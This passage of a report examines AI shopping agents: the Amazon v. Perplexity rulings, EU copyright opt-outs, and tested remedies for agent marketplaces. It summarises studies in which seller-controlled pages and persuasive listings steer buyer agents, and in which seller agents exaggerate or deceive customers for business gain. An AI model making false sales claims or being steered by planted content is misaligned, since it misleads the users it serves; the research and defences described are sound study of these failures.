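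Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that trespass is still trespass when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon had earlier sent Perplexity a legal threat demanding that it stop Comet from shopping in the store, and Perplexity had called the threat bullying.

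On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She drew on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that kept using Facebook accounts, with their owners' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended her order within days, and it never took effect.

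The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to go in. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a report of the hearing on Stockopedia.

On 4 August 2026 the court decided that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site. Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then contacts Amazon. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert had conceded that Perplexity's machines make no direct requests to Amazon.com.

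The opinion, quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), describes the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access without permission, and that word does not cover a tool. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If using an agent on a site that forbids it counted as unauthorised access, ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime. The Californian claim failed for the same reasons, and the court lifted the injunction. It added that banning Comet would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

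This accurately describes how the requests travel, but is less complete about who is in control. The user asks for a chair, and Perplexity's servers work out each click. The reasoning may also not extend to agents that run on their operator's machines. When ChatGPT fetches a page, for example, the request comes from a cloud network, not the user's laptop. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's analysis, reads the opinion as an invitation to examine exactly what each provider does. A provider that does too much would become the one gaining access, but nobody yet knows where that limit is.

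In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then changed its approach and, on 20 September, began to block Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself. In an amended complaint filed the next day, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers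 contradicted. Constantin notes that the block and the amended complaint both rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

### What the courts have not decided

The August ruling covers one meaning of "access" in two statutes, based on the evidence then before the court. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The case has gone back to the lower court, and WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists contract, tort and intellectual property claims as still open.

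Such claims have worked before. Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that brokers used to buy up scarce tickets. Ticketmaster won on several grounds against the software's maker, even though, as Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves.

Users are in the most awkward position. A footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, which its customers have agreed to. If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be the one breaking the contract. Amazon is more likely to close an account than to sue someone over a single purchase, but losing an account could be a serious penalty for a person who didn't know the agent was unwelcome.

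Goldman sees no easy answer. If every website could make its preferences legally binding, people would need to check each site's terms before sending an agent there. But a server's owner needs some right to exclude visitors, if only to stop attacks, and Amazon had made its wishes very clear.

### The European copyright opt-out

In the European Union, a publisher can also object through copyright. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved that use. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable. Marro and colleagues describe two emerging formats, AIPref and TDMRep, in which a site could state whether it permits training, storage or summaries.

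It is unsettled whether the opt-out covers an agent that reads a page for one user. The directive defines text and data mining broadly, as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information. An agent that reads forty listings to find chairs with adjustable armrests is arguably mining text and data under this definition.

But a reservation only removes one exception to copyright and doesn't forbid anyone to visit a page. It matters only to an agent that needs that exception, and a shopping agent may not need it. Copyright doesn't protect bare facts such as a price or a seat height. Another EU rule allows temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that this rule covers the copies a browser makes while someone reads a page. An agent that opens a page, takes one fact and discards the rest has a good argument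 that the rule covers its copies too.

The claim is much weaker for a company that stores the page and uses it to answer other people's questions, because the copy remains after the visit and has commercial value of its own. The opt-out is therefore probably most useful against stored copies and long extracts, and of little use to a shop that wants to stop an agent from comparing its prices.

### What follows for publishers and public bodies

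A shop that refuses an agent may lose the sale to a competitor. A publisher that earns its money from advertising has less to lose, since the agent wouldn't have looked at the adverts. But the agent can still answer questions about the publisher's subject, and if it can't open the original report, it may rely on someone else's summary. Chen and colleagues found that refusals changed what agents told their users for most of the affected pages.

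Publishers that want to refuse agents shouldn't depend on robots.txt to block fetches that agents make for users. A login or a paywall gives firmer control, because the publisher then decides whom to admit instead of trying to detect unwanted agents. Publishers that charge for access should set a price for reuse as well as for the first fetch.

A public body, such as a tax office or a local council, has no adverts to protect and wants people to get the right answer whether they read its page or ask an agent. Its main risk is refusing agents by accident, through a setting at the company that delivers its pages. Staff can check by asking the main assistants to read an important page. A test that only copies an agent's name could mislead them, because it might be blocked as an impostor when the real agent would be let through.

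An outdated copy of public information can do more harm than an outdated listing for a chair. If a polling station moves on the morning of a vote, an agent may still give the old address that evening. The council can't recall the stored copy, and the page's expiry settings may have no effect. But the council can put the date and how long the information is valid in the page's text, which the model will at least read. Outages can also last longer for agents than for people, because some services store a failed fetch and leave the page out of their answers even after it is working again.

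Public bodies may still want to limit what agents do. An agent that explains who qualifies for a housing benefit is helpful, but one that submits a claim based on a guess about someone's income could get that person into trouble. A permission manifest could let agents explain the benefit but require a person's confirmation before they submit a claim. Agents don't have to obey the manifest, so the form itself should also ask the claimant to confirm the figures in a step that the agent can't complete alone.

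## What can platforms, developers and governments do?

A marketplace that admits AI agents still controls what they read and in what order, and decides what happens to sellers who lie. Developers shape how their models behave as buyers and sellers, and governments can set rules for both marketplaces and developers. Researchers have tested some remedies, but others are only proposals.

### Showing what a product delivers

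Seller agents exaggerate because they lose nothing by it and buyers can't check their claims. *Toolflation* proposes that platforms publish their own records beside each seller's description. A tool store has records of its tools running, so it can list the fields each one returns. A furniture marketplace could publish its records of delivery times and returned orders.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why good sellers would welcome this. Suppose five shops deliver 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55% of their orders on time, and each can prove its record. Buyers at first assume that a silent shop is average, at 75%, so the two best shops gain by showing their records. The remaining three average 65%, so the 75% shop gains by showing its record too. The last two average 60%, so the 65% shop also discloses. Only the worst shop stays silent, and buyers can infer from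 this that it is the worst.

Voluntary disclosure works if sellers can't fake their records, showing them costs little, and buyers treat a missing record as a bad sign. A language model acting as the buyer might not make that inference, but it doesn't need to if the platform publishes every seller's record.

*Toolflation* did not test this remedy, but the checking may be cheap, since running 20 tools a total of 600 times cost $8.94. The closest test is in *Advertising to Agents*, where a model had to choose between two tools, one of which couldn't do the job. For example, the user wanted to email 120 people, and one tool could reach only three. When the limits appeared in prose and the weaker tool's description also contained praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time. Putting the limits in structured fields raised this to 75%, and removing the praise as well raised it to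 88%. For GPT-5.4-mini, only removing the praise helped. Platforms may therefore need to hide sales text from agents as well as publish records. However, the experiment's fields were accurate by design, and a fixed set of fields can leave out whatever makes a product unusual.

A more basic difficulty is that most marketplaces never see the products they list, so they can't test them the way a tool store can test a tool by running it. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* that the seller is often the only source for a product's attributes, so the platform has to rely on customers' complaints.

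### Penalties based on complaints

Complaints are an imperfect guide, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake and some misled ones never complain. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that allows for both. After each round, the platform lowers a seller's reputation by

$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D-\tau)$$

Here *D* is the seller's complaint rate and *τ* is the rate an honest seller would get from mistakes, plus a margin. A rate below *τ* brings no penalty. The seller's reputation, *r*, runs from 0 to 1, *c* sets the overall severity, and *λ* makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, whose claims buyers question less. With the study's *λ* of about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none.

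In markets simulated from real brands' catalogues, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. Buyers also fared better than under any of the alternatives. But these results depend on a note that the software gave sellers' agents after their score fell, suggesting that they reconsider their recent behaviour. Every policy in the comparison included this note. The agents cut their false claims only when they received it, and the penalty alone barely changed what they wrote. A real platform can lower a seller's reputation, but it usually can't add text to the seller's own agent.

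Complaints also work only for faults that buyers notice. A buyer will notice if a chair listed with adjustable armrests arrives with fixed ones, but may never find out that the "organic" fabric they paid extra for isn't organic.

### Shuffling the list

Platforms can counter position effects by shuffling the order of listings. In *Advertising to Agents*, both GPT-5.4 models chose the first of two identical tools far more often than the second, by about 72 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. No fixed order can correct for both biases, but a random order gives every seller the same chance of appearing in whichever position an agent favours.

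This is fairer to sellers, but it doesn't make the agent choose better. In the tool markets that collapsed, it only replaced choice by position with random choice. Agents also need a usable difference between the options. In *Advertising to Agents*, position had no effect on GPT-5.4-nano when one tool plainly didn't cover the required region or language. For numeric limits, structured fields without praise cut the gap between positions from 71 points to 20.

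Shuffling is easy to program, but a marketplace that sells the top places may lose revenue. Shuffling also discards useful information if the original order reflected how well each chair matched the request. A sensible compromise is to rank thousands of chairs by relevance and shuffle only the few that score about the same.

### Filtering out persuasion

Platforms can also look for listings written to sway the model's choice. The filter that Nimase and colleagues tested caught gibberish but let through most of the confidently written prose. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, do much better against one kind of prose. Their system uses a language model to score each listing for five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a conclusion. It relies mostly on the highest of the five scores. Two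 simpler checks look for unnatural text and exaggerated relevance. The platform moves flagged listings to the bottom and records the reason, so the seller can appeal.

The main test used 1,152 texts produced by CORE, the method that put products first in about four out of five of its inventors' trials. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the reasoned comparisons and 96.2% of the imitation reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 texts that had pushed their target into the top three. Paraphrasing every listing or cutting it short worked nearly as well, but these methods cost between 4.0% and 4.5% of honest products their top-three place, whereas SCI-Defense did this to only 0.6%.

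The filter was much worse at catching manipulation that doesn't rely on argument. It flagged only 2.7% of listings with added statistics, 2.1% of those rewritten in an authoritative tone, and fewer than 1% of texts claiming that a product suited every conceivable user. These methods also moved rankings much less than CORE did. When Yu and colleagues shortened CORE's texts to the length of an honest listing, the texts lost most of their effect, but the filter caught few of those that still worked. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew how the filter worked and could try to evade it.

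The filter is designed not to check whether a claim is true, so a seller who falsely states in plain words that the armrests adjust will probably pass. It may also flag honest sellers who write enthusiastically. In a marketplace with a million honest listings, it would wrongly flag about 12,000. One of the study's authors is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system, so an independent test would be especially useful.

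### Making the agent check its sources

An agent's developer can add defences that work on any website. *SafeGEO* tested five of them on recommendations in six product categories, including office chairs. In each case, a seller controlled one source, which promoted a product that didn't suit the user, while the other sources were truthful. When the seller's page was truthful too, models put the unsuitable product in their top three recommendations 3% to 13% of the time, depending on the model. With realistic manipulation, they did so 78% to 91% of the time.

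| Instruction to the agent | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Require clear support for important claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| Give reasons and cite sources | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| List supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
| Compare claims across all the sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
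| Ignore commands found in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |

The percentages show how often the unsuitable product reached the top three. Listing the evidence before ranking worked best, probably because the agent then noticed the contradiction before choosing a product. Asking only for reasons made two of the three models worse. Ignoring commands made little difference because most of the manipulation was misleading evidence rather than commands.

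Even the best defence left the unsuitable product in the top three at least 39% of the time. In a closer analysis of Gemma, the model still put the product in the top three in 58.6% of the responses where it recognised the product's shortcoming. The extra checking also uses more computation on every purchase, and for Devstral it slightly reduced how often a best-matching product reached the top three. Gemma and Devstral are mid-sized models, but the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also easy to mislead without a defence.

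### Testing models as sellers

Before releasing a model, a developer could test whether it tends to write false claims when it acts as a seller's agent. Filters and checks deal with such claims only after the agent has written them. *Toolflation* suggests giving the model accurate facts about a product and a reason to exaggerate, but no instruction about honesty, and then counting the claims that contradict those facts.

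The test could identify a bad seller early. In all four markets that collapsed, it took at most three rewrites for unsupported claims to rise above the highest level seen with the other models, and this happened no later than the round in which buyers' success first fell. The test would also be inexpensive to run without buyers. The sellers and the model that counted their claims accounted for about $260 of the study's $6,297 model costs, and almost all the rest went on buyers. The test would need some substitute for the sales figures that the sellers saw, but that should be easy to supply.

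*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that deal directly with customers. To separate dishonesty from ignorance, its benchmark, KnownLieBench, first checks that the agent can state the truth. It then gives the agent a business incentive to deny a customer something they are entitled to, without telling it to lie. According to *Toolflation*, some models deceived the customer and others almost never did.

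A model that scores well under one set of instructions may score badly under another. In the tool markets, one sentence asking for accuracy restored buyers' success with Gemini sellers. But when Yang and colleagues told sellers to win at all costs and tried six ways of asking them to be honest, between 43% and 93% of the claims that sellers added were still false. Their sellers used older models and were under much more explicit pressure, which may explain the difference. A useful test should therefore include instructions that a ruthless vendor might write, as well as neutral ones.

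Developers also have a commercial reason not to run the test, because some of their customers sell weak products and would do better with a model that exaggerates. Publishing the scores would help marketplaces decide which seller agents to admit, but a developer whose model scored badly would probably publish only if required to.

### Auditing shopping agents after each update

Auditors can test for sponsorship bias by repeating a request with a different sponsor, and can test for the effects of listing order and wording in the same way. They need to repeat these tests because updates can change how an agent chooses, as Google's update to Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the ACES shop. They also can't learn much about one model by testing another. In *Advertising to Agents*, a "Sponsored" label made four of five models choose the promoted tool less often, by 26 to 34 points, but hardly affected DeepSeek-V3.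 A warning about commercial partners noticeably changed only Claude's choices.

Audits should also cover a range of tasks. Praise never led the GPT-5.4 models to choose a tool that didn't cover the right region or language, so they would have passed an audit limited to such cases. But when a user needed to handle a 300 MB file, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit 50% of the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. The researchers also held back three kinds of task until they had decided how to analyse the results. Regular audits should keep some tasks secret too, because developers could otherwise train their agents to pass the known ones.

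The main obstacle to auditing is still access, because outsiders can usually test only the underlying model, without the company's own instructions and payment arrangements. Published results could also help sellers exploit an agent's weaknesses, which is a reason to tell the developer first. But keeping the results secret indefinitely would leave users with no way to compare agents. The existing studies strongly support auditing, though they don't show that audits lead companies to improve their agents.

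### The AAIO paper's programme

Companies may not adopt these remedies voluntarily. Floridi and colleagues propose a broader programme of technical standards, transparency, ways for users to challenge recommendations, public education and more equal access to agents. They hope market incentives, industry norms and user challenges will limit the harm without "heavy-handed regulation". But they say privacy, intellectual property, liability and accountability will need "robust and comprehensive" rules, because current law seems inadequate.

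These positions are compatible if regulation sets a minimum and markets handle the rest, which seems to be what they intend. But they don't specify which harms their "baseline protections against the most serious harms" would cover, so it remains unclear what would be left to markets.

Markets can correct bad agents only if users recognise them, and most people in Project Deal and the e-book experiment failed to do so. Published audits could give users the information they lack. Without audits, an unhelpful agent that sounds helpful may be as commercially successful as a helpful one.

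Standards need agreement, adoption and a reason to comply. Floridi and colleagues suggest building on robots.txt, llms.txt, MCP and the work of the international AI standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. But agents rarely read llms.txt, and some ignore robots.txt. Even a widely adopted technical standard may not stop manipulation. MCP gives shops a standard way to describe their tools, but it doesn't ensure that the descriptions are true. A standards body would have to distinguish legitimate AAIO from manipulation with a testable rule, such as one requiring evidence for factual claims, and marketplaces would have to exclude sellers who broke it.

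Users could challenge recommendations more effectively if the agent kept a record of the alternatives it rejected and the payments its operator received. They would also need time to cancel an order. But few people will review every routine purchase, such as toothpaste, because that would defeat the purpose of delegating. These safeguards are more useful for expensive or unusual purchases.

Education works best when it teaches something specific, because general advice to be careful with AI gives people much less to act on. In one replication, asking for a comparison table removed the models' bias towards sponsored products, and anyone can learn to do that. Equal access would require someone to pay for capable agents for people who can't afford them, and those agents would also have to be loyal to their users. A free agent funded by sellers could give poorer users access but worse advice.

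Regulators need a clear idea of the offence, access to companies' instructions and logs, and staff who can repeat the tests. They also have to act before the product changes again. British regulators' discussions with Meta before Muse's launch show that existing consumer law can have some effect before a product is released, although the discussions didn't reveal how Muse ranks products.

### A right to send an agent

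All these measures assume that agents can reach the sites they need. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that the law should make it harder for platforms to shut out agents that act for users. By "normative infrastructure" they mean a shared set of laws, norms and practices for agents' access to websites. They propose three principles:

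- *Delegation.* If a person may use a service, that person should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent.
- *Transparency.* Platforms should disclose how they treat agents. Agents should identify themselves and whom they act for, although where a person could browse anonymously, the agent need only show that someone authorised it.
- *Proportional restriction.* A platform should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and should use the least restrictive method that works.

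Under these principles, a marketplace could limit an agent that overloads its servers or block one that commits fraud, but it couldn't admit its own shopping agent and exclude rivals just to protect its position. Pattison and colleagues also doubt that protecting advertising income justifies a ban, because the law lets people use ad blockers.

They see two routes in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might treat secret blocking as deceptive if it affects which services people pay for. Congress or the states could require disclosure and common ways for agents to identify themselves. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a related bill, the AI AGENT Act.

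Platforms can reply that they own their servers and that they have no general duty to help competitors, as the US Supreme Court affirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. Pattison and colleagues accept that this limits what courts and regulators can do, so they want new legislation. They also report platforms' claims that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, and would let platforms restrict agents on the basis of such costs. The ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a few weeks after their paper, weakened one legal obstacle to agents but left platforms free to rely on their terms of service.

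The delegation principle doesn't fully account for the interests of the agent's operator. Pattison and colleagues argue that an AI agent, unlike a human delegate, gains nothing for itself from using someone else's access. But the company operating the agent may benefit. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale, so a shop forced to admit Muse could be admitting a competitor for its advertising income. Pattison and colleagues assume that agents will owe their users duties of loyalty, which the law doesn't yet clearly impose. A right of access would be much easier to defend if it applied only to agents whose operators had accepted such a duty.

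### How strong is the evidence for each response?

| Response | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published delivery records | Claims that buyers can't check | Moderate: well-established theory and a related test of structured fields, but no test in a market of agents |
| Penalties based on complaints | False claims that the platform can't check | Weak to moderate: simulations only, with help from software inside the sellers' agents |
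| Shuffling the order | Position effects | Strong for fairness between sellers, but it doesn't improve the agent's choice |
| Filtering persuasive text | Listings written to win over the model | Strong against one known method, weak against false facts and vague claims |
| Listing the evidence before ranking | Misleading pages controlled by sellers | Moderate: it helped all three models tested, but much of the harm remained |
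| Honesty tests for seller models | Exaggeration by sellers' agents | Moderate: the tests separate models clearly, but their effect on releases is unknown |
| Repeated audits of buyer agents | Hidden biases that change with updates | Strong evidence of the problem, little on whether audits fix it |
| Technical standards | Incompatible systems and unclear limits on manipulation | Mixed: some are widely used, but adoption alone doesn't prevent manipulation |
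| User challenges | Poor or disloyal recommendations | Weak: users often don't notice the problem |
| Education | Uncritical reliance on agents | Weak in general, though asking for a comparison table worked in tests |
| Equal access to agents | Worse deals for people with weaker agents | Moderate evidence of the problem, none for a particular remedy |
| A right to send an agent | Secret or unjustified blocking | Legal and ethical argument, with no test of its effects |
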